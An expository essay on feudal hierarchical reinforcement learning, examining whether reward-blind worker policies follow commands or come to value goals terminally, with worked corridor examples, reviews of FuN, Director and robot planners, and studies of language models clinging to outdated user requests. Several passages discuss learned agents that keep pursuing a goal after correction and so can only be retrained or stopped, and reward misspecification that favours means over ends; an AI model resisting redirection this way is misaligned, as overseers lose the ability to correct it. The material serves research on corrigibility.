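# Goal-following and terminal valuing in reward-blind worker policies

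## Workers, managers and goals that have gone out of date

Feudal reinforcement learning builds a learning agent in layers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In the feudal version, an upper part of the agent, the manager, sets goals, and a lower part, the worker, chooses basic actions to try to reach them. Dayan and Hinton introduced the scheme in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), rewarding the lower levels for achieving the goals they were given, whether or not those goals were good ones.

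Suppose a worker in a corridor has the right end as its current goal. This goal made sense while the manager was learning, because the reward was at the right end. The reward has since moved to the left end, but the manager has not yet learned of the change, so the goal stays the same and the worker keeps walking right.

The worker may only be executing a command, in which case it would turn round as soon as the command changed. Alternatively, training may have made it pursue the right end for its own sake, so that a new command would not turn it. Both accounts predict the same walk as long as the command stays the same. A less tidy version of the question arises for a network without a separate manager and worker, where a step that was useful during training might become something the network pursues regardless.

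### Policies, rewards and commands

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of layered agents of this kind, gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and a policy doesn't have to be anything more than that. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) compares it to the stimulus–response rule of animal learning theory, though he adds that more complicated agents also learn models of their surroundings and plan with them. So a policy can be very good at reaching a place without containing a representation of it, and whether a particular policy contains one has to be investigated.

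Training aims at the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with every further step of delay, so a policy that gets there sooner has a higher return. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state s onward if it follows the policy π:

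v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s]

Reward and value often differ. A doorway may give no reward and still have a high value, because the reward is in the next room.

An ordinary policy takes only the state s as input. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes an input g, so a single network can serve many goals. This input, called a "command" here, may be a vector, a location or a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues define a goal as a command together with a reward function that scores states by that goal and a continuation function that sets the time scale of the pursuit and can end it.

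In a feudal agent, the manager gives the worker a goal. The manager learns from the task reward, which the environment gives for the job as a whole, and the worker learns from a pseudo-reward for reaching that goal. In the strict form of this arrangement, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls reward hiding, only the top manager receives the environment's reward, so the workers are reward-blind. Some designs are less strict. For example, the worker in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learns from a weighted sum of the task reward and the pseudo-reward.

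### The corridor

A small version of the opening case has a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The worker starts at cell 2 and can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. There are two commands, "left end" (cell 0) and "right end" (cell 4). The worker gets a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the commanded end and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

An episode ends only at the commanded end. If the command is "right end" and the worker wanders into cell 0, it gets nothing and the episode goes on; under that command cell 0 is just another cell. (In the three-part definition of a goal, the continuation function is 0.9 until the worker arrives and 0 after that.)

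The task reward is at the right end while the manager is learning and moves to the left end afterwards. The worker is reward-blind, meaning that it neither receives the task reward as an input nor learns from it.

A goal in this corridor becomes stale when the worker still pursues it after it has stopped serving its purpose or after another goal has replaced it. In the opening case, the command remains in force after its purpose has gone. The manager might also switch the command to "left end" while the worker is at cell 3. A worker that continues to cell 4 after the switch differs from one that never got a new command, because its behaviour stayed the same even though its input changed.

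### Means and ends

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because, and only as far as, it serves another goal. It pursues a terminal goal for its own sake. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You want chocolate, so you plan to drive to the supermarket. You need your keys to get into the car, so you pocket them. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and you take the keys back out of your pocket. Nobody has to talk you out of each step separately, because you wanted each one only as a way to get the chocolate.

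Yudkowsky also gives a formal version. An ideal decision-maker has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a set of beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. Its terminal values are in the utility function. Its instrumental values follow from its beliefs and are not stored separately, so they change when the beliefs do. If you come to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, you immediately stop valuing penicillin, but what you ultimately care about stays the same.

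Unlike the shopper, the worker in the corridor keeps walking to the right end after the task reward has moved elsewhere, even though the right end was only a means to that reward. This doesn't establish that the right end is a terminal goal for the worker. In a companion essay, *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky describes someone who is paid for every car door they open and has no stake in whether the driver reaches the shop or the buyer gets the chocolate. That person needn't value open doors for their own sake. Yudkowsky uses the example to illustrate large organisations, which have to pay for what they can measure today, whereas a single person can usually keep the whole chain in view. A feudal agent is a single program, but its builders have organised it like a large organisation.

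Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish means from ends in terms of reward and value. An end has high reward, while a means may have low reward but high value because of what it leads to. They use a three-state example to show how much harm confusing the two can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward and which it can leave only with a small probability ε at each attempt. When it leaves, it enters the means state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the end state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state, or it can stay and receive −1 at each further step.

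Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full round then lasts 102 steps on average (100 in the common state, one at the means, one at the end) and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer's reward function is wrong only at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1. Under this faulty function, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The policy that scores best under it therefore goes to the means and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

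A milder form of the error can have the same result. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of confusion β, where the faulty reward is, up to shifting and scaling, the mixture (1 − β)·reward + β·value. They prove that in the three-state example any fixed β above zero leads to the same result once M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only that example, where the result depends mainly on two features: the agent can't return to the end often, and it can stay at the means indefinitely. The corridor lacks the second feature, because the episode ends when the worker arrives, so it can't collect its pseudo-reward twice.

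Still, the three-state example resembles feudal training in that both reward the means, though the designer in the example does so by mistake and a manager does so on purpose. Marklund and colleagues establish which policy a given reward function favours, but they do not show that a trained network has come to treat a means as an end.

Terminalization is the further step in which an instrumental goal becomes a terminal one. It can't happen to Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker, whose instrumental values are only a by-product of its beliefs, but animals and trained networks have no such guarantee. Barto describes a learned process that partly resembles terminalization, called secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus repeatedly paired with a reward comes to reinforce behaviour on its own. This falls short of terminalization because the stimulus might stop reinforcing behaviour if the pairing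 ended.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Much of the technical literature calls the pseudo-reward an "intrinsic reward" and the task reward "extrinsic". These terms don't settle whether the worker values its goal intrinsically, though a newcomer could easily take them to mean that it does.

The word "intrinsic" is awkward here because psychologists already use it in their own sense. To them, intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for some separate outcome. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against confusing this distinction with the one between internal and external causes, and illustrate the difference with a child's homework. A child who works to avoid being punished by their parents has an external cause and an extrinsic motive. A child who works because they believe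 it will lead to a dream job has an internal cause, but the motive is still extrinsic because the homework is a means. Only the child who does the maths problems for fun has an intrinsic motive.

In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" mostly describes where a reward comes from or what it is for. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the word for rewards that encourage exploration and are often independent of any specific task. *FeUdal Networks* uses it for the worker's reward for following the manager's directions, which has little to do with free curiosity. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) defines an intrinsic reward as one that belongs to the agent's own learning algorithm, and notes in a footnote that psychologists use the term differently.

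Barto, who has worked on intrinsic motivation in machines for years, doubts that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can be cleanly separated. The learning procedure works the same way wherever the reward comes from, and an animal's reward signals all arise inside its body, even those triggered by a pat on the head. He places rewards on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic.

Calling the corridor's pseudo-reward "intrinsic" does not settle whether the worker values its goal for its own sake. The reward is intrinsic in the sense that the agent generates it internally, but the manager gives it as a means to something else. If the worker resembles any of the three children, it is probably the one avoiding punishment, and even that comparison may credit the worker with too much, since a bare stimulus–response rule does not represent consequences. "Pseudo-reward", an older term that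 Klissarov and colleagues also record, avoids this ambiguity.

### Why the answer matters

If the worker executes commands, an outdated goal is easy to fix. The manager, or a person standing in for the manager, changes the command to "left end" and the worker turns round, with no retraining. Dayan and Hinton thought their design would be most useful where the set tasks can change, and that use depends on being able to redirect the worker this way. If the worker values the right end for its own sake, changing the command does not redirect it, and someone has to retrain, replace or physically stop it. People may also discover the problem late, because the worker looks perfectly obedient as long as the commands happen to agree with what it values.

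In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue that someone who pursues a goal as a means takes a good deal of care with the rest of the plan. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But someone fetching cocoa powder for that cake will try not to smash the eggs in the rush to the shop, because the cake needs them too. Wentworth and Lorell connect this care to corrigibility, roughly an agent's openness to correction by others. One commenter objected that pursuing a means, such as money, can undermine the end it was meant to serve, so whatever keeps track of the end must be able to call off the pursuit.

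A reward-blind worker is a concrete example of that objection. Its pseudo-reward depends on reaching the cocoa and not on the eggs, so neither answer to the puzzle gives a reason to expect the worker to protect the rest of the plan. Only the manager can protect it, and the manager can influence the worker only by changing the command it gives.

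## How a worker learns without seeing the task reward

### The feudal maze

Dayan and Hinton built their system for mazes, in which an agent searches a grid for a goal square. They divided the grid into quarters, then divided each quarter the same way, down to single squares, and assigned a manager to every region at every level. Most managers are also sub-managers, which take orders from the level above and give orders to the level below, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

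A manager can give the level below five orders. North, south, east and west mean taking the agent into the neighbouring region in that direction, and * means searching for the goal within the current region. The top manager can only order a search because its region is the whole maze, and the lowest level can only move because a single square contains nothing to search.

Under reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded only for carrying out its order. If it fails, it gets no reward, even if the failure happens to take the agent to the goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the agent has ever found the goal, since they have orders to practise on from the start.

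A companion principle, information hiding, limits the inputs of each level. A sub-manager sees its own manager's order but not the order its manager received. A manager is told whether its subordinates carried out an order and at what cost, but not how they did it. It represents the agent's position only as finely as its own orders require. This keeps each level's learning problem small, but Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager with access to the higher order could sometimes bypass its manager and do better. If every level had all the higher orders as inputs, though, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

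Each level learns by Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Dayan and Hinton index these values by the command g as well as the location, giving Q(s, g, a), so the best action in a given square can differ between the commands "east" and "south". Each manager's action is a command to the level below, and the lowest level's action is a step in the maze.

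When a step takes the agent into a new region at some level, the manager at that level updates its Q-values only if all the levels below it followed their orders. Suppose a manager orders a move east, but a sub-manager that is still learning goes south instead and enters the region with the goal. Without this rule, the manager would credit the order "east" with a success that came from going south.

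All the levels learn at once, and a manager's order gets better results as its subordinates improve, so it isn't obvious that the system will ever converge. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises a proof by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos that Q-learning does converge to the correct solution at every level. They argue that the manager's environment changes smoothly as the lower level learns, then eventually stops changing, and that Q-learning can still converge in such an environment.

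Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary "flat" Q-learning, which has no managers, on a 32-by-32 maze. They measured the number of steps to the goal, averaged over all possible starting squares. The feudal system was slower at first because many of its steps didn't carry out the higher-level order and it also had to learn which orders were impossible. Later it learned much faster than the flat system, because a manager that expects the goal to be in a distant region can send the agent there with one large-scale order. Across mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook the flat one in fewer iterations when the task was more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and warned against reading too much into the results.

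They then moved the goal. The feudal system again started slowly and then learned faster. Its low-level Q-values already contained routes around the maze, so it could explore efficiently once it had slowly learned to stop searching in the old place. Managers order the searches, so they were presumably the main cause of the delay. If so, the maze resembles the opening corridor example, in which an outdated command sends a competent worker to the wrong end. But the graph shows only the number of steps to the goal, so some low-level habits may also have persisted.

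Manenti and Iannelli (2025) repeated this test in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a two-level agent to reach a green tile in a small grid of rooms. The manager picked tiles as goals, and the worker got a reward for reaching the tile the manager had picked. They then moved the green tile to another room and trained the agent again. They had considered that the worker's skills might carry over, or that training on the first tile might bias the agent towards it. The pretrained agent converged after about 6,816 episodes, while an agent trained from scratch on the new tile took about 8,620. The earlier training helped on balance, but a saving of a fifth is modest and could conceal some bias towards the old tile.

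### What a command means to a worker

Dayan and Hinton say that sub-managers need not "understand" (their quotation marks) their commands at first. After learning, a command's meaning for a sub-manager "consists of the way in which that specification influences its choice" of further orders. For the lowest level, which gives no orders, the meaning is how the command influences its choice of steps.

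The corridor makes this concrete. The worker keeps a table of Q-values and changes one entry after every step:

Q(s, g, a) ← Q(s, g, a) + η[r_g + γ max Q(s′, g, a′) − Q(s, g, a)]

Here s′ is the cell in which the step ends, η is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and r_g is the pseudo-reward under command g. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the term containing it is zero when the worker reaches the commanded end, because the episode is over.

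Suppose that all entries start at 0 and the command is "right end". The first entry to change is the one for moving right from cell 3, because that step earns the pseudo-reward of 1. Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left from cell 2 isn't worthless, because the worker can turn round in cell 1 and come back. Its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. With enough practice, the whole table settles at these values (to three decimal places):

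| Cell | "Right end": move left | "Right end": move right | "Left end": move left | "Left end": move right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | episode over | episode over |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 4 | episode over | episode over | 0.729 | 0.656 |

In cell 2, the two values swap when the command changes. If the manager switches from "right end" to "left end" while the worker is in cell 3, the worker starts using the other half of the table, where moving left is worth 0.81 and moving right is worth 0.656, so it immediately turns around.

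The task reward isn't used to compute any of these sixteen numbers. If the designer doubled it, moved it to the other end or turned it into a penalty, a fully trained worker's table would stay the same. Only the manager's preferred command would change. The task reward can therefore influence what a reward-blind worker practises and how much, but not what counts as success. For example, if the manager never gives the command "left end", the right-hand half of the table stays at zero.

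On Dayan and Hinton's account, the command "right end" gets its meaning for this worker from the half of the table it selects. If the trainer had given the pseudo-reward for "right end" at cell 0, the worker would go left on that command. For a worker that went right under both commands, the two would mean the same thing.

This account of meaning is quite thin because it depends only on the worker's choices. The table contains a score for each step, without a map of the corridor or a description of the right end. A more elaborate worker might represent the right end as a destination and plan a route to it, but if it made the same choices, the command would have the same meaning for it. The account therefore doesn't settle whether either worker values arriving. Dayan and Hinton seem content with this, joking that their design makes the rat's mind "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B.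 F. Skinner, the behaviourist who trained animals with rewards and avoided talking about what they wanted.

### FeUdal Networks

Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the feudal idea to neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, FuN, played Atari games from the screen image. These games had no predefined division into regions, so the manager had to learn its own space in which to set goals.

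A perceptual module turns the image into a list of numbers that both the manager and the worker use. From this list the manager computes a vector s_t, its own summary of the situation at time t. It then outputs a goal g_t, a vector of length 1 that specifies a direction of change in s. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because the worker can follow them more reliably than it can reach arbitrary locations, and because one direction can be useful in many situations.

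The pseudo-reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matches the recent goals:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1, …, c

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In two dimensions, if the goal is (1, 0) and the summary has changed by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A change of (6, 8) would also score 0.6, because the cosine depends only on direction. The formula averages this score over the last c steps, and c was 10 in the experiments.

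The manager learns from the task reward by the rule

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

where θ stands for the manager's adjustable parameters and A_t is the advantage, meaning the return that followed minus the return that the manager had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved, and if they went worse, away from it. Dayan and Hinton's managers had to discard the steps on which their subordinates disobeyed. This manager can learn from disobedience too, because the rule gives credit to the direction the agent took and not to the one the manager ordered.

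The worker might still learn to ignore its goals, and the design includes a safeguard against this. The worker adds up its last several goals, so that a new command takes effect gradually, and multiplies the sum g by a learned matrix W to get a shorter vector, w = Wg, of 16 numbers. It also computes a vector for each available action from what is on the screen, and the better an action's vector matches w, the more probable that action becomes. A layer of this kind normally includes a bias, a learned constant b, so that w = Wg + b. Training could then shrink W to zero and keep b, and the worker would respond to the screen alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues left the bias out, so if W shrinks to zero, w is zero too, every action gets the same score, and the worker chooses actions at random.

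They conclude that the manager's goal always influences the policy. This is true of any worker that does better than chance, but the influence may be slight. Suppose W retains only the first coordinate of the goal, and this coordinate is positive in every goal the manager gives. Different goals then change the length of w but not its direction, so the worker favours the same action under all of them, only more or less strongly. The missing bias therefore rules out one way of ignoring the manager, but testing whether the worker follows the manager's commands still requires looking at the worker's behaviour.

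FuN's standard worker learns partly from the task reward, so it is not reward-blind. It learns from the weighted sum R + αR′, where R is the task return, R′ is the return from a cosine-based pseudo-reward, and α is a weight that the experimenters drew at random between 0 and 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge that this is softer than the original feudal proposal. In their 3D maze tasks, the agent also received the reward as part of its observations. Later summaries can be misleading. Klissarov and colleagues, for instance, give only the cosine term as the worker's reward.

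Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a worker on that term alone as one of several variants they tested to see which parts of the design mattered. This purely feudal version did better than the other variants in the same comparison but worse than the full system, so the worker evidently benefits from the task reward. The comparison measured game scores, so it doesn't show which worker followed its goals more faithfully.

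Another variant kept the architecture but dropped the pseudo-reward. Training then adjusted the manager's goals like any other signal inside one large network, in whatever way improved the worker's actions. This variant scored significantly lower. Vezhnevets and colleagues had argued that such training would strip the goals of semantic meaning and make them "just internal latent variables".

They use "meaning" in a more demanding sense than Dayan and Hinton, who require only that goal vectors can influence the worker's choices. The vectors in this variant can still do that, but nothing in the training ties a particular vector to movement in a particular direction. In the full system the pseudo-reward makes that connection, so an observer can ask whether the worker did what the goal specified.

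### From informed to blind workers

Designs called "feudal", and their close relatives, differ widely in how much of the task reward their workers receive. They already differed in 1992, when Dayan and Hinton mentioned two pole-balancing systems by J. W. Jameson. In one, the low-level agent learned only to follow the path the high-level agent commanded, while in the other both agents received the same reward from the world.

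One way to sort the later designs is to ask whether the worker's training signal would change if the task reward changed but the worker's situation, command and actions stayed the same. If it would, the worker is not reward-blind.

Workers in the option-critic architecture, which Klissarov and colleagues describe alongside the feudal methods, learn directly from the task reward and have no pseudo-reward of their own.

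Mixed rewards like FuN's remain common. *HERAKLES* (2025) rebuilt FuN as a baseline and gave the pseudo-reward a weight of 0.5. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), the manager indicates whether a drone or a ground carrier should take an order, and the worker matches the order to a particular vehicle. The worker receives a share of the overall reward, plus a bonus for following the manager's preference or a penalty for going against it. Manenti and Iannelli made the mixture adjustable with a coefficient ζ on the worker's share of the task reward. At ζ = 0 the worker is reward-blind, and it learned more slowly than workers that received some task reward.

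Some workers get the task reward only indirectly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, reward the lower level with the upper level's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the upper level expected. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to teams of agents in three layers. They point out that their workers have no direct access to the environment's reward, but the advantage is calculated from that reward, so it still affects what the workers learn.

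In the corridor, suppose the manager has learned to expect a task return of 1 from the command "right end", and the reward then moves to the left end. The worker walks right as ordered and the task return is 0, so the advantage is −1 and the worker is penalised for obeying. A reward-blind worker would have received its usual reward of 1 for obeying. Li and colleagues prove that improving the lower level on their advantage-based reward also improves the task return, a guarantee that does not hold for a worker that learns only to obey. Workers that are indirectly informed about the task reward in this way should not be called reward-blind, even though they never receive it.

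Many designs have fully reward-blind workers. Examples include the original maze design, the purely feudal version of FuN, and HIRO, a 2018 method. As Klissarov and colleagues describe it, HIRO's pseudo-reward depends only on the distance between where the worker ends up and where the manager wanted it. *S3* (2026), a method for choosing more stable subgoals, still rewards its worker in essentially this way. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) adds a small fraction of the worker's return to the manager's objective, so that the manager learns to avoid goals that the worker can't reach. The worker still receives none of the task reward.

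*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the worker a reward of 0 when it reaches its current waypoint and −1 for every other step. As under the obedience rule, the manager gets credit for a subgoal only if the worker reached it. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned nothing from a disobeyed order, but this manager records the failure as a return of zero and so learns to avoid subgoals that are out of reach. If the worker got part of the way, the manager also gets credit for the last waypoint the worker reached.

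The best evidence that a worker can do well on demanding tasks without seeing the task reward comes from an agent called Director. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, criticised earlier systems for giving the task reward to the worker, which made it unclear how much the manager contributed. Director's manager sets a new goal every eight steps, and its standard worker learns only from how closely the agent's state matches that goal. Trained this way, Director solved difficult mazes with a simulated four-legged robot and learned a wide range of other tasks. On standard benchmarks it lagged somewhat behind DreamerV2, a strong agent without a hierarchy, and adding the task reward to the worker's training closed the gap. As in FuN's ablation, hiding the task reward from the worker reduced performance, though in Director the reduction was smaller than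 Hafner and colleagues had expected.

Director's worker learns without the task reward, but its input may still contain information about where the reward is. That input is a description of the situation from a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Director's world model is also trained to predict the task reward.

Information about the task can also reach the worker through demonstrations. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) train an agent for a text-based crafting game. Its worker first imitates human players and is then rewarded only for completing subgoals. This second stage is blind to the task reward, but every demonstration ends in success at the whole task, so the worker begins the stage with habits that served the final goal. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the lower level learns entirely by imitation, and only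 the choice of goals is learned by reinforcement. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a controller that steers the internal activity of a sequence model. The lower levels of these last two systems are not reward-blind workers in the sense used here, because they don't learn from a pseudo-reward for reaching goals.

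Ahilan and Dayan (2019) came closer to complete blindness in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, which makes the manager and the worker separate agents. In one task, the worker moves among twelve coloured landmarks, and only the manager can observe which one is correct. The worker's reward depends on its distance from the landmark the manager names, even if the manager names the wrong one. The framework also allows workers to have their own immediate costs, and a worker with costs that belong to the task would be less than fully blind. Ahilan and Dayan trained the worker for the first 10,000 episodes before the manager had learned anything. The manager then named landmarks more or less at random, so even its choice of commands gave the worker no information about the task.

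## Four reasons a worker may keep to an outdated goal

In the corridor, the manager switches the goal from "right end" to "left end" while the worker is in cell 3, but the worker still steps into cell 4. It may do this for any of four reasons. The old command may still be in the place where the worker reads its commands, or in the worker's memory of earlier ones. The worker's weights may instead contain a habit that cell 3 triggers, or a preference for the right end under every command. Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others.

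### The command was never refreshed

Many robots now have a manager and a worker that run at different speeds. The manager is a large model that may need a second or more to choose the next step of a task, while the worker has to adjust the motors many times a second. The robot would keep stopping if the worker waited for the manager, so designers keep the current goal in a cache. The manager overwrites the cache when it has a new goal, and the worker reads it whenever it acts.

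*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that works this way. Its manager writes a subtask into the cache about once a second, and the control loop reads the cache about 30 times a second. If the manager is slow or fails, the worker continues with the cached subtask. Even when the manager runs on time, a goal can be about 30 control steps old before the manager replaces it.

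The number of control steps per plan varies between systems. In *HIPC* (2026), which controls a humanoid robot, the planner runs twice a second and the controller 50 times, so each plan covers 25 steps. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026), each plan covers 12 steps, and the controller keeps executing the "last known valid intent". *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) uses a much slower planner, which revises the plan about every ten seconds while the robot takes 15 actions a second, so each plan covers about 150 actions.

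Dey and colleagues also measured how the delay affected the robot's success on simulated tasks. The robot completed 47.2% of the tasks when the simulation paused for planning, and 43.9% when the robot kept moving, with a median delay of 9.6 seconds before a new plan took effect. Slowing the planner further raised the median delay to 43.7 seconds and lowered success to 35.5%. Outdated goals probably account for only part of this loss, because a slower planner also corrects fewer mistakes.

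A new plan can already be out of date when it arrives, because the robot has kept working in the meantime. Before applying the plan, Dey and colleagues delete any operations that the robot has already completed.

A worker may also keep to an old goal because its next actions are already queued. Some workers compute their actions in batches, and at 50 actions a second, a batch of 50 fixes the next second of movement. A new command has no effect until the queued actions run out or the system discards them. The overview *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a longer queue commits a robot further to an old plan.

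Overwriting the cache and emptying the queue clear this kind of persistence without retraining. As a safeguard, *DynaHarness* (2026) gives every command a step budget and a lease that expires, so an old command lapses even if nothing replaces it.

None of this helps if the manager itself is outdated, as in the opening corridor example, because it will refresh the cache on time with the same old goal. A robot's manager may keep a written record of progress, and if the record falls behind, the manager may order a step the robot has already finished. Cai and colleagues trained their manager to catch this error by leaving the latest completed subtask out of the record in a tenth of its training examples. The correct answer in those examples was the updated record with the right next subtask.

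The record matters most when the scene doesn't show what the robot has done. Adding salt to a stir-fry hardly changes the camera image, and robot policies that worked from the whole instruction, without a manager, tended to salt the dish repeatedly or not at all.

Frequent updates don't guarantee an up-to-date goal either. In *OPENHELIX*, Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) varied how often a large model sent its signal to a fast robot policy, from every control step to once every 60 steps. Performance hardly changed, even when the objects were moving. The signal mostly encoded the instruction, and it stayed almost the same as a block moved across the scene. It did contain some visual information, because performance dropped sharply when the large model received no images. A signal can therefore be only one step old and still fail to reflect what has happened since the task began.

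The worker carries out the command it receives, so it behaves the same way whether the cache or the manager is outdated. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the cache with the manager's latest decision. If both contain the old goal, the manager needs correcting and the worker can stay as it is.

### The old command survives in memory

A worker may receive the new command and still act on the old one. FuN's worker does this by design, because it acts on the sum of its recent goals. With c = 10, the sum contains eleven goals, the current one and the previous ten. Suppose that all eleven are the same unit vector g, and that the manager then reverses its goal to −g. Once k new goals have entered the sum, it equals

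(11 − k)g + k(−g) = (11 − 2k)g

The sum is g at k = 5, so it still points in the old direction, and it flips to −g, the new direction, at k = 6. The last old goal leaves the sum at k = 11.

The worker's preference changes gradually over these steps. Suppose it has two actions, and each old goal in the sum adds 0.4 to the lead of the action that suits the old direction, while each new goal subtracts 0.4. FuN converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the following values if the scene stays the same:

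| New goals in the sum | Sum | Probability of the old action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11g | 98.8% |
| 3 | 5g | 88.1% |
| 5 | g | 59.9% |
| 6 | −g | 40.1% |
| 8 | −5g | 11.9% |
| 11 | −11g | 1.2% |

The 0.4 is only an illustration, but the crossover comes between the fifth and sixth steps whatever its size. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* sums eleven goals in its equation but describes the sum in the text as covering the last c goals. With ten goals, the old and new directions would tie at the fifth step, and the new direction would still outweigh the old one at the sixth. The manager also pools its own last ten outputs, so its goal may turn slowly too, which would lengthen the total delay.

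The pseudo-reward lags too, because it compares recent movement with the previous ten goals, so during training the worker receives some reward for not turning at once. If it continues in the old direction, it still earns 0.8 one step after the switch and 0.6 after two, and its reward reaches zero after five.

Eleven new goals are enough to clear the sum, but other kinds of memory have no such limit. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each step to the next. If it takes the goal as an input, that state can preserve a trace of an old goal for as long as the learned weights allow. FuN's worker has a recurrent network that receives the screen image but not the goal, so it can retain where the agent has been heading but has no direct record of the goal. Resetting the state clears such traces, along with any useful information it holds.

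Language agents have a problem similar to that of feudal workers because the conversation serves as their memory. When a user replaces a request, the old one remains in the text that the model processes before it acts. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied this in eight language models that search databases for a user. After the user changed a detail, a simple classifier could still identify the old value from the model's internal activity at the original mention, with 87–90% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

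The old value might have been readable without affecting anything, so Dokme and Heck also hid the original mention from the model in searches where it had used an outdated value. Hiding the mention corrected 17 of 28 errors in one model and 47 of 121 in another, while hiding unrelated text corrected only 7–11%. The old mention therefore caused some of the errors, but not all. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models still depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

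Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks. Average accuracy was 55.4% in an ordinary multi-turn conversation and 49.9% when the user changed one requirement partway through. The old requirement can't explain most of this drop, because harmless clarifications also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%. A comparison within single messages is more informative. The models got 90.9% right when the message stated the revised task directly, but 85.1% when it stated the old task and then the change.

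An agent may also store a summary of the conversation, and the old goal can remain in it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a test in which a user withdrew or changed a rule. Models given only the conversation followed the old rule in 1 of 35 trials. They followed it in 26 of 35 when the experimenters inserted an outdated list of the rules in force, and in none when the list was updated. Deleting the old request from a summary may not be enough, since conclusions the agent drew from the request can remain. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) therefore proposes rewriting the history as a statement of what the user currently wants and removing those conclusions as well.

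### The scene triggers a habit

Some workers continue with an old task even when no old command is left in the cache or memory. The robot policies in *DeRail* (2026) did so after the experimenters discarded all unexecuted actions and cleared the stored context. *DeRail* attributes this to a trajectory prior, a learned tendency to continue whatever task the current scene suggests. In ordinary demonstrations, a robot whose gripper is close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the policy has seen few examples where the gripper is near the bowl but the instruction is about something else.

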